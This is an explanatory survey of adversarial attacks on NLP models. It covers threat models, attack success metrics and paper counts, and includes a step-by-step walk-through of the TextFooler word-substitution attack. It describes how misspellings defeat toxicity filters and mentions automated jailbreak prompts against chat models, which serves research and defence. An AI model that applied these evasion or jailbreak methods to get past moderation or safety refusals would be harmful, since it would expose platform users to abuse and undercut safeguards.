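# Adversarial robustness research in natural language processing: how it is organised, how it is tested, and its place in machine-learning safety

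## What adversarial text is and how attackers are described

Adversarial robustness research in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, examines whether language models still behave correctly when someone deliberately alters their input. The field centres on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so that a model gets them wrong even though the right answer is still the same. Researchers build attacks, which are procedures for finding such inputs, and defences, which help models withstand them. The systems affected include spam filters, comment moderation tools and chat assistants.

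Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give an example in which adding one letter changes a model's output. The model was a copy of Google's BERT language model adapted to reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. An attack program changed "film" to "films" in the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". Both versions are plainly negative, but the model classified one as negative and the other as positive.

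A model of this kind is a classifier, which assigns each text one label from a fixed set, here "positive" or "negative". It computes a number for each label, called the confidence score, and outputs the label with the highest score. Some systems show users the score and others show only the label, which makes a large difference to an attacker. The change from "film" to "films" is called the perturbation.

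Ordinary testing would seldom find a very rare failure. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compare a system that never fails with one that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests of the second system would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker who searches for it may find it, so attacks can test a system's worst case even when nobody expects a real attacker.

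Comment moderation has real attackers. Perspective, a service that Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched in 2017, gives text a toxicity score from 0 to 100%. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) typed altered insults into its public demonstration page. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" in a comment on climate change that ended in "you're an idiot" lowered its score from 84% to 20%. Adding a dot inside the word "stupid" lowered another comment's score from 86% to 2%. According to *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), the service had not improved significantly since those experiments.

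Hosseini and colleagues also tried the reverse and found that "You're not an idiot" still scored 73%. This is not an adversarial example by the definition above, because the word "not" changes the right answer. The fault is that the score barely changed. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, call a model oversensitive if its output changes when the meaning has not, and overly stable if its output stays the same when the meaning has changed.

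### From spam filters to chat models

Attacks on text classifiers are older than the term "adversarial example". *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) began with spammers, who were already padding emails with innocent words and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. It modelled this as a game in which the spammer gains if an email passes the filter but loses something with each change. For example, an email altered too heavily no longer sells the product. The spammer therefore makes the changes that get the email through with the least loss, and makes none if the loss would exceed the gain. The model assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it.

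Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004, with work on spam, and call it a misconception that it began with images, as many later papers say. The image work did give the field its name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes to photographs too small for people to notice could make neural networks misclassify them. Size alone did not explain the effect. On pictures of handwritten digits, random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while changes chosen to mislead the network, about a sixteenth as large, reduced that to zero.

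Attacks on neural text models followed within three years. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. They changed an average of 9.18 words in reviews about 71 words long, and the network misclassified all 2,000 reviews, which came from its own training data. Their procedure did not require replacement words to fit the sentence. Text had become a subject of its own by about 2017, when Jia and Liang attacked question-answering systems. They added a distracting sentence to the end of a paragraph, and the average score of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, credit Jia and Liang with the first adversarial examples for neural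 text models, though the film-review attack came earlier.

In 2023 the target shifted again, to chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. People had already been getting round those refusals with prompts they wrote by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a method for generating such prompts automatically. Some of these prompts also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose internals the researchers could not see, but success rates varied widely between systems.

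### A formal definition

For images, a numerical limit determines which changes are allowed. Let x be the original picture, x′ the altered one and D a measure of the distance between them. Then x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, for some small ε, and the model misclassifies x′. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) brought into use a common choice of D, the largest change to any single pixel. The definition assumes that changes within this limit never alter what the picture shows.

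This assumption fails for text, and Zhang and colleagues give three reasons. Pixel values vary continuously, but text is made of separate symbols, so there is no word a tiny distance away from "film". Readers notice a changed letter or word, whereas they don't notice a slightly darker pixel. A small edit can also reverse the meaning, so deleting "not" from a review may change its correct label. The number of edits is therefore a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" is also a single edit, but any reader still takes the word as an insult.

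Morris and colleagues replaced the single bound with a list of conditions. Let F be the model and x a text that F classifies correctly. An altered text x′ is a successful adversarial example if

G(F, x′) = true, and Cᵢ(x, x′) = true for every i from 1 to n.

The goal function G checks whether the attack has produced the intended result, such as any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Each Cᵢ is a constraint, a yes-or-no test that compares the altered text with the original. The image definition is a special case with one constraint, D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

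Their constraints fall into four families, which they illustrate with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" A semantic constraint requires the new text to preserve the meaning, which rules out "a winter's day". A grammatical constraint rules out "Shall I compares thee". An overlap constraint limits how many characters may differ, which rules out a version full of digits and stray symbols. A non-suspicion constraint requires the text to look unaltered, which rules out "Am I gonna compare thee" because few readers would take it for Shakespeare, even though it keeps the meaning.

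The constraints on an attacker depend on the task. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar, while someone sharing a pirated document with willing readers doesn't care whether it looks altered, as long as those readers can read it. Keeping a text's meaning does not always keep its correct label. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label.

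A program that searches through thousands of candidate texts produces too many for people to check, so researchers use automatic tests instead. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the guide to TextAttack, a widely used software library for such attacks, distinguishes two kinds of similarity. Visual similarity means that the texts look almost alike. It is measured by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. For semantic similarity, a second language model usually converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and the program computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A value near 1 counts as "same meaning", and the experimenter chooses the cut-off. That choice matters a great deal, since one attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% when Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints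 to match human judgement.

### Threat models

The definition does not specify the attacker. A threat model does, by stating what the attacker wants and knows, what they may change, and what resources they may use. Carlini and colleagues consider this necessary for the work to be scientific, because a claim of robustness with no stated attacker is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker who may replace the whole text always succeeds. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by much the same criteria.

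A news site might run every reader comment through a filter like Perspective and hold back those that score above a threshold. The New York Times planned a similar system in 2017, with human moderators backing up the filter.

The attacker's goal is to get an abusive comment published. Security researchers call this evasion and class it as a violation of integrity, since the filter still works normally for everyone else. Biggio and Roli distinguish integrity violations from attacks on availability, which make a system useless to legitimate users, and attacks on privacy, which extract information from it. They also distinguish evasion from poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data. Perspective's demonstration page invited users to correct its scores, and Hosseini and colleagues pointed out that attackers could use these corrections to poison the system.

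An attack is targeted if it aims at one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. With only two labels there is no difference, because each input has only one wrong label. The direction of the error still matters. For example, a commenter trying to get past a toxicity filter wants an abusive remark to be allowed and gains nothing from having a polite one blocked.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the filter. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, and can compute its gradients, which show how small changes to each part of the input would affect the score. Someone with a copy of the filter could work out which word contributes most to the toxicity score and which replacement would lower it fastest. Papernot and colleagues attacked their review classifier in this way.

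Few commenters have such a copy, but researchers assume that attackers do. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Carlini and colleagues add that a model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands weaker ones, but not necessarily the reverse.

In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. If these include confidence scores, the attack is score-based. Hosseini and colleagues ran this kind of attack by changing a word, reading the new score and trying again. A score is informative even when an attempt fails, because a drop from 84% to 60% shows that the change helped. A decision-based attacker learns only the final decision, such as whether a site published a comment. Most changes then have no visible effect, so the attacker has little to guide the search. Chen, Gao and colleagues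 (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security research should concentrate on decision-based attacks, since people who post abuse do not normally see scores.

A transfer attack avoids most contact with the target. The attacker gathers comments similar to those the filter was built for, trains a substitute filter on them, attacks the substitute with white-box access, and then posts the result on the real site. The method works because different models often share mistakes, but how often varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues altered digit images to defeat one classifier, then tested them on others. The error rate on the second classifier ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

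Papers do not all use these terms in the same way. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) treats transfer attacks as a type of decision-based attack. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses "gray-box" for attackers with partial knowledge and "no-box" for those with no access. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the target. A commenter who has never queried the filter still knows that it looks for abuse, and so knows which words to misspell.

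Jia and Liang's experiments give some idea of how much access to a system helps an attacker. They ran three attackers against the same four question-answering systems and measured F1, a score for the overlap between the words of a system's answer and those of the correct one. The systems averaged 75.7% on unaltered paragraphs. An attacker with no access, who added a random distracting sentence from a set that human reviewers had approved, lowered the average to about 43%. A second, who could try up to five approved sentences on a system and keep the most damaging, lowered it to 31.3%. A third, who could query the system thousands of times and read its probabilities, lowered it to 6.7%. Access does not explain all of that last drop, because the third attacker could also add ungrammatical strings of words.

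Permitted changes are the same thing as the constraints Cᵢ. The abusive commenter needs the insult to stay readable but does not need to hide the change, so a misspelling that every reader notices and understands is enough. Chen and colleagues criticise much earlier work for requiring changes that nobody would notice.

The last part of an attacker's description is the query budget, which usually caps the number of calls the attacker may make to the target model. Chen and colleagues object that common word-substitution attacks need hundreds of queries per text, which is implausible for someone posting under a real account. Hosseini and colleagues suggested that sites could tighten the budget by temporarily blocking users whose comments fail the filter several times.

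An attack's success rate means little without these details. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, likewise states that attack success rates in that field are not directly comparable across threat models or objectives.

### Measuring an attack

Suppose researchers test the comment filter on 1,000 texts and it classifies 900 correctly. They attack those 900 and leave out the other 100, which the filter already gets wrong. The attack flips 720. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that reach their goal, 720 out of 900, or 80%. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the filter still gets right, 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. The two are linked:

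after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − ASR) = 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

TextAttack's guide reports a run on 200 film reviews. The model classified 157 correctly, and the attack changed its prediction on 128 of those, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 81.5% and an after-attack accuracy of 14.5%. A successful attack took 32.7 queries on average.

Each figure leaves something out. A second filter that classifies only 600 of the 1,000 texts correctly, and then misclassifies 420 of those under attack, has an ASR of 70%. This makes it look more robust than the first, but its after-attack accuracy is the same 18%. Papers also define success differently. Carlini and colleagues note that some count any change of label, whether or not the model was right to begin with.

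The ASR also depends on validity, which is whether an altered text still has the meaning or label that the experiment assumes. If readers judged that 300 of the 720 flipped comments were no longer abusive, the filter would have been right to pass them, and the ASR would fall to 420 out of 900, or about 47%.

Both measures also depend on how hard the attacker tried. Researchers would like to know the model's worst-case accuracy, which is its accuracy when the attacker finds the most damaging change the rules allow for every text. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible because there are too many permitted changes to check. A better attack might succeed on some of the 180 texts where this one failed, so 18% is an upper limit on the filter's accuracy against the strongest attacker under the same rules.

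### Four uses of adversarial text

Much of the work on adversarial text serves purposes other than stopping criminals. Chen and colleagues distinguish four roles for such text. In the security role, altered texts expose weaknesses that real attackers could exploit in a deployed system. In evaluation, researchers use them to measure how a model copes with input unlike its training data, such as the varied ways users write. Altered texts can also help explain a model, since the words whose replacement flips a label are evidence of what the decision depended on. In data augmentation, developers add altered texts to the training data to improve performance and robustness.

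An adversarial text's role determines which constraints make sense. Texts for augmentation should be fluent and close to the originals, or the model will learn from damaged examples. A spammer or an abusive commenter cares first about getting the message through intact, and then about speed. Chen and colleagues complain that most papers mix the roles, claiming to reveal security problems while testing on film reviews, where an attacker has little to gain. The complaint does not apply to Jia and Liang, who presented their distracting sentences as a test of reading comprehension and did not need a realistic attacker.

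### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to produce content it was trained to refuse. It resembles evasion in that someone words an input to defeat a safeguard. But an adversarial example makes a classifier give a wrong answer, whereas a successful jailbreak may produce an accurate answer that the model should have withheld. The NIST taxonomy reflects this difference by listing evasion among integrity violations of predictive systems and reserving a separate category, misuse violations, for generative systems.

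The formal definition still applies, but F now returns a passage of text, and G is true if that passage contains the forbidden content. No stored label can settle this, so a person, a set of rules or another model must judge each response. Judges may disagree about whether a vague answer counts, or a confident but useless one, so the ASR depends on the judge. The constraints are also looser. The attacker is the person typing the prompt, so the alteration doesn't have to be hidden from a reader, and the prompt can look odd as long as the request stays the same. *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial research with large language models, lists this lack of clear definition among the reasons progress has become hard to track.

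## Counts and reviews of the research papers

Most counts of this research cover much more than text. Some include papers on adversarial examples for every kind of machine learning, from image recognition to malware detection. Others cover AI safety papers, with robustness as one topic among many. Counts limited to NLP are small or use broad categories such as "trustworthiness", so the size of the text literature has to be estimated from partial figures.

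### Adversarial-example papers on arXiv

The best-known count comes from a list of arXiv papers kept by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. arXiv is a website where researchers post preprints, papers that may not have passed peer review. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had 13,697 entries when Carlini stopped updating it in September 2025.

A group at Waseda University in Tokyo continues Carlini's list automatically. Its program represents each paper by its words, giving most weight to those that are frequent in that paper and rare elsewhere. A statistical model trained on Carlini's entries then estimates the probability that the paper belongs on the list, and the group includes every paper with an estimate of 40% or more. The continuation had 2,806 papers from 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026, or about 245 a month.

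The classifier has an AUC of 0.998, which means that if one picks a random paper from the list and a random paper from outside it, the classifier scores the listed one higher 99.8% of the time. The share of selected papers that belong on the list can be lower, because almost everything on arXiv is about something else, and even a low rate of false alarms can add many unrelated papers. The entries for August 2026 include *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection*, whose title describes using machine learning to detect attacks on databases. They also include papers on poisoning, jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model during training).

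Few papers on this list are about text. The August entries are sorted by score, and the first title about a text-only language model is twenty-second, after papers on traffic signs, aerial photographs, malware and robots. Later entries include a decision-based attack on text classifiers, a study of filters for scam text messages and a benchmark of ways to evade content moderation.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break published defences, started with 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years. A simple classifier found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 of these, roughly one in six, that might be about defending against them. The rest include theory, surveys and measurement as well as attacks. Further filtering, which included a check for public code, left 40 separate defence repositories.

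An older count, by Toner and Acharya (2022) in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science that groups papers by their citation links. They looked for groups in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained safety keywords. They found 42 groups and cut them to eight by reading titles and abstracts. Three of the eight were about robustness, with 4,406, 967 and 781 papers. Their estimates of how many papers in each group were relevant imply a total of about 5,600 robustness papers.

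The largest of these groups was almost entirely about adversarial examples. The robustness groups had hardly any papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and grew quickly from around 2017. The eight safety groups together held 15,197 papers, compared with more than 1.9 million in AI as a whole, so Toner and Acharya estimated that safety made up less than 1% of AI research. They also suggested that the prestige of adversarial examples might have led researchers to neglect related problems. Their data end before the release of ChatGPT.

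### Safety papers at the large conferences

A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, reliability (including truthfulness and explanation), ethics or general capabilities.

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
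|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The number of safety papers grew 111-fold over the period, but the conferences grew too, and the share of safety papers rose about 25-fold. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024.

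Of the 2,328 safety papers, 298 were about adversarial robustness and 286 were about red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find a system's failures. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, was the largest topic, with 657 papers. Robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, made a similar count of 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 to find out whether safety research deals with racism against Black people. The papers came from ten conferences: the same three, the general AI conference AAAI, three NLP conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three on ethics and society. The number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract.

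The two counts give similar shares for each year, but they are not independent, because both used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes, and most of the papers are the same. Silva checked the labels by running samples through another company's model. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics for 98% of papers. Raw agreement on whether that concern was central to the paper or a side issue was lower, at 85%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. One author then judged 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original labels in 96 of them.

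The counts differ for the early years. In Silva's data, interpretability and related work made up 56% of safety papers in 2020, whereas the other count puts robustness ahead until 2023. The counts include only 34 and 26 safety papers, so relabelling a handful could change the order of the topics. The claim that interpretability overtook robustness in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that researchers' interests changed.

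The two counts also divide attack research differently. Silva counts 127 papers on adversarial robustness and 422 on red-teaming, compared with 298 and 286 in the other count, but the two topics together make up 25% of safety papers in both. The combined share is more reliable than either part because the topics are hard to separate. For example, a paper on finding prompts that defeat a chat model's refusals could reasonably go under either heading.

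Silva also recorded what kind of evidence each paper used. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated measurements, 21% designed attacks, about 1% studied people, and 0.8% drew on deployed systems. These figures cover all safety topics. They come from titles and abstracts, so they miss small human studies reported only in the body of a paper.

### Counts of NLP papers

In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of NLP research, for papers from the main programmes of ACL, NAACL, EACL and EMNLP between 2021 and 2026. They kept 2,169 whose titles contained at least one of 30 words connected with trust, including "adversarial", "jailbreak", "bias" and "alignment".

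A language model then assigned topics to these papers but did not remove any. The total is therefore a count of matching titles, and it may include papers that use the words in another sense. In translation research, for example, "alignment" has long meant matching words between two languages. The search also misses robustness papers whose titles use none of the 30 words.

Gupta and colleagues looked more closely at TrustNLP, a yearly workshop on trustworthy language technology that published 144 papers in its proceedings from 2021 to 2026. One author and two language models labelled each paper from its title and abstract, and the author settled disagreements. The robustness category, which covered attacks, defences, backdoors, jailbreaks and red-teaming, had 27 papers, with none in 2021 or 2022, 6 in 2023, 5 in 2024, and 8 each in 2025 and 2026.

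The number of robustness papers rose from 2023 roughly in line with the workshop itself, which grew from 28 papers in 2023 to 41 in 2026. Robustness made up 21% of its papers in 2023, 20% in 2026 and 19% over all six years. Gupta and colleagues found that the workshop's mix of topics was close to the average of the four large conferences. If this holds for robustness, those conferences published roughly 400 papers on the topic between 2021 and 2026. The estimate is crude because it depends on a keyword search and on a workshop that published only eight papers in each of its first two years.

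Papers on jailbreaks were harder to label. Before the disagreements were settled, Cohen's kappa between the human and each of the two models was 0.75 and 0.71 for robustness, but only 0.53 and 0.51 for a category called "machine ethics and safety". For example, the human labelled *Break the Breakout* (2025), which is about defending chat models against jailbreaks, as robustness alone, while both models labelled it as robustness and safety.

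Two other reviews drew smaller samples from the same archive. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on the safety of large language models from 2020 to 2024. Most dealt with English, and even other widely used languages received little attention. For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues chose 80 papers on the security of language technology by hand. They searched for "security" together with words such as "adversarial" and "backdoor", read the titles, and checked the abstract when a title was unclear. They chose the sample to study research ethics, and its size does not indicate the size of the field.

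These numbers are small compared with the conferences' output. ACL received more than 8,300 submissions in 2025, according to its *2025Q3 Reports* (2025). It accepted 1,699 papers for the main conference and another 1,392 for Findings, a companion series for papers that pass review but are not selected for the main programme. Silva and Gupta and colleagues counted only main-conference papers, so they left out 45% of the papers ACL accepted in 2025.

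### Why the totals cannot be combined

Adding these figures together or dividing one by another would be misleading. Silva's 127 robustness papers equal less than 1% of Carlini's 13,697, but that ratio does not measure the share of adversarial-example research that reaches a leading conference. The two counts cover different periods, and Silva put the robustness of specialised image models, the subject of much of the arXiv list, in the reliability class rather than with robustness. Adding the two numbers would count some papers twice, because many researchers post a preprint and later publish the same paper at a conference.

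Definitions of safety vary even more. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve venues, five of them in NLP, including Findings. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 on safety or ethics. Their definition of safety was broad and included robustness, while Silva chose a narrower one taken from the policies of leading AI companies. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. Only 27% counted as safety under the narrower definition, while 31% were classified as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

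This kind of rule is especially hard to apply to text classifiers. Under Silva's instructions, adversarial robustness counts as safety for large language models and as reliability for narrow vision models. An attack on a film-review classifier doesn't fit clearly into either category, because the model processes language but is hardly the "highly capable" system the definition describes. Part of the apparent growth of robustness as a safety topic may therefore come from researchers switching from classifiers to chat models while doing much the same work.

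Counts are much larger when AI safety is defined broadly. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research worldwide, counts 11,829 AI safety articles from the United States from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, some 25 times as many as Silva found at ten conferences over a similar period. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review that includes safe control of robots and adaptation to new data, found "adversarial" and "attack" among the most prominent terms in its papers.

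Preprints and conference papers can also show different trends. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the weaknesses of language models, found that work on hallucination, where models make things up, grew significantly on arXiv. The share of such papers at ACL also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they lack peer review and could lead to double counting. However, a conference count misses work that was rejected or never submitted, which can be a lot in a field that posts results online so quickly.

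### Authors, funders and countries

The 2026 count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers also looked for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A program searched the first page and the acknowledgements of each safety paper for their names, and a language model checked the matches. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. (The other 45 papers of that year could not be retrieved because their titles had changed.)

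The share fell from 56% in 2019 to 16% in 2026, but the 2019 figure is based on only nine papers, and a single paper more or less would have moved it by 11 percentage points. Treating the nine as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 81%. Even 27% is well above the 2026 figure, so the share has probably fallen, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The search also misses about a tenth of affiliations and any organisation not on the list. Most of the growth clearly came from researchers without a visible link to the specialised safety groups, although those groups' output also rose.

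Across all years, about 600 of some 2,300 papers had a link. Researchers at MATS, a training programme for people entering safety research, led 48 papers, compared with 46 for the Montreal institute Mila and 42 for Google DeepMind. The figure for Mila is probably too high, because the classifier sometimes credited it with papers its members had only co-written. If a paper counts for every organisation with an author on it, the companies lead, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next most frequent philanthropic funder appears in ten. These figures cover safety research as a whole, and robustness papers may have a different mix of authors and funders.

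The 6,442 papers on safety and ethics that Roytburg and Miller studied had 20,690 authors, of whom 4,564 wrote more than one. Among these repeat authors, 83% of co-authorship links were between people in the same field, which Roytburg and Miller see as evidence of a deep split between safety and ethics. But about half of the repeat authors had published work containing keywords from both fields, so the fields are more divided in collaboration than in subject matter.

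The country figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory also cover AI safety in general. China ranks second to the United States with 6,772 articles, followed by Germany with 2,588, the United Kingdom with 2,471 and India with 2,327. Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States. India's grew by 1,481%, which suggests a very low starting point. An article with authors in two countries counts for both, so the national totals overlap. Carnegie Mellon University had the most articles of any organisation, at 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588.

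Toner and Acharya's figures are older but more relevant to this subject. In their groups of robustness papers, output from both the United States and China grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, with the United States still clearly ahead. China was much less active in interpretability, where the European Union came second.

### How reviews sort the work

How a review article classifies these papers affects which ones seem alike. Jia and Liang's 2017 attack on question-answering systems, which added distracting sentences to paragraphs, is a useful test of classification schemes because it fits awkwardly into most of them.

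Many reviews sort attacks by whether they change characters, words or sentences. Jia and Liang's main attacks belong under sentences, but one of their attackers could add strings of words that did not form a sentence. Changing "film" to "films", an example from Morris and colleagues, fits two categories because it adds one character and also replaces one word with another. The scheme also assumes a particular kind of writing. One of the TrustNLP papers listed by Gupta and colleagues attacked models of Tibetan by altering syllables, which are larger than characters and often smaller than words.

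Sorting by the attacker's access to the model separates white-box from black-box attacks, and often score-based from decision-based ones. This is more useful to someone defending a system because it shows what an attacker would need. But Jia and Liang tested three attackers with different amounts of access, so a review that gives each paper one label has to leave out two of them.

A review arranged by task would place Jia and Liang under question answering and Dalvi and colleagues under spam filtering. That suits readers who build systems for those tasks, but it separates similar methods. Both papers describe misleading a model by adding irrelevant text, which the spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' paper did by padding their emails with innocent words. The tasks studied in attack papers are also a poor guide to where attackers are active, as work on deployed systems shows.

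Defences need their own classification scheme, and early reviews covered them only briefly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) compared three earlier reviews and found that the one by Zhang and colleagues, the only one devoted to text, dealt mostly with attacks. Its section on defences covered data augmentation, adversarial training (training on altered texts) and distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another. All three change how developers train a model. Hosseini and colleagues' proposal to block users after several failed comments does not fit this list because it changes the website rather than the model.

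Lent and colleagues labelled each paper as attack, defence or both based on its title and abstract, because they wanted to record how authors present their own work. A paper that presents an attack and offers a defence only in a later section therefore counts as an attack, so the labels do not measure how much defence research the papers contain.

The ratio of attack papers to defence papers cited in a review depends mainly on the review's subject, so none of the following figures gives the balance for the field. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted the papers cited by reviews of machine-learning security and privacy. A general review from 2018 cited 40 attack papers and 22 defence papers, and a 2021 review of attacks on speech recognition cited 39 attack papers and 20 defence papers. A 2023 review of certified robustness, which concerns mathematical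 proofs that a model will withstand certain changes, cited 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers.

Recent reviews often start from distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for papers on robustness, generalisation and "OOD" (out-of-distribution) inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. It limited the search to large language models and pre-trained models, which learn from general text before developers adapt them to a task. A paper that matched several keywords could be counted more than once, so the shares reported for different topics overlap.

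This approach groups deliberate attacks with ordinary changes, such as questions on an unfamiliar subject or reviews written in a new dialect. Developers who want a reliable product have good reason to study them together, but the approach leaves out the attacker's effort. The systems Jia and Liang tested did worse when the attacker could try several approved sentences than when one was chosen at random from the same set. The inputs had shifted in the same way in both tests, so the lower score came from the search.

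## Attack experiments on text classifiers

Most attack experiments on text classifiers use a program that automatically searches for changes to the text that make the classifier fail. The best known is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* as a simple baseline for later attacks. Researchers still use it. For example, *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests a defence against TextFooler and two other attacks of similar age, all at their default settings.

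### How TextFooler works

TextFooler is a score-based black-box attack. It first works out which words matter most to the model. Let F_Y(X) be the model's confidence in the correct label Y for a text X. The program deletes each word w in turn and computes the word's importance:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w).

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the program adds the rise in the new label's score to that word's importance score. It then sorts the words by importance and drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to damage the grammar.

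Suppose a model classifies the review "A tedious film with clumsy dialogue" as negative with a confidence of 0.96. All scores in this example are invented.

| Word deleted | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
|---|---:|---:|
| tedious | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| clumsy | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| dialogue | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The program starts with "tedious". It looks for substitutes in a collection of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together, and takes the nearest words, up to 50, whose cosine similarity to "tedious" is above 0.7. Suppose these are "boring", "tiresome", "monotonous", "slow" and "boredom". A part-of-speech filter removes "boredom", which is a noun. The program then puts each remaining word into the sentence and uses a second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to compare the new sentence with the old one. Suppose the sentence with "slow" falls below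 the similarity cut-off.

The target model scores the three remaining sentences. Its confidence in "negative" is 0.97 with "boring", 0.74 with "tiresome" and 0.62 with "monotonous". None of them changes the label, so the program keeps "monotonous", which lowered the confidence most, and moves on to "clumsy".

Three substitutes for "clumsy" pass the filters: "awkward" (0.55), "ungainly" (0.41) and "inelegant" (0.36). The last two turn the prediction positive. The program chooses the one that keeps the sentence closer to the original, say "ungainly", even though "inelegant" lowers the confidence further. The result is "A monotonous film with ungainly dialogue". The attack changed two of the six words and took 13 queries: one for the original sentence, six for the deletions and six for the substitutes. If the program had run out of words to replace before the label changed, the attempt would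 have counted as a failure.

### TextFooler's results

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples from each of seven datasets. Five were classification tasks: sorting news by topic, detecting fake news, and telling positive from negative in single-sentence film reviews (MR), full-length film reviews (IMDB) and Yelp reviews. The other two, SNLI and MultiNLI, tested textual entailment, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each task they trained BERT, then among the strongest language models, and two older kinds of neural network. These are the results for BERT:

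| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
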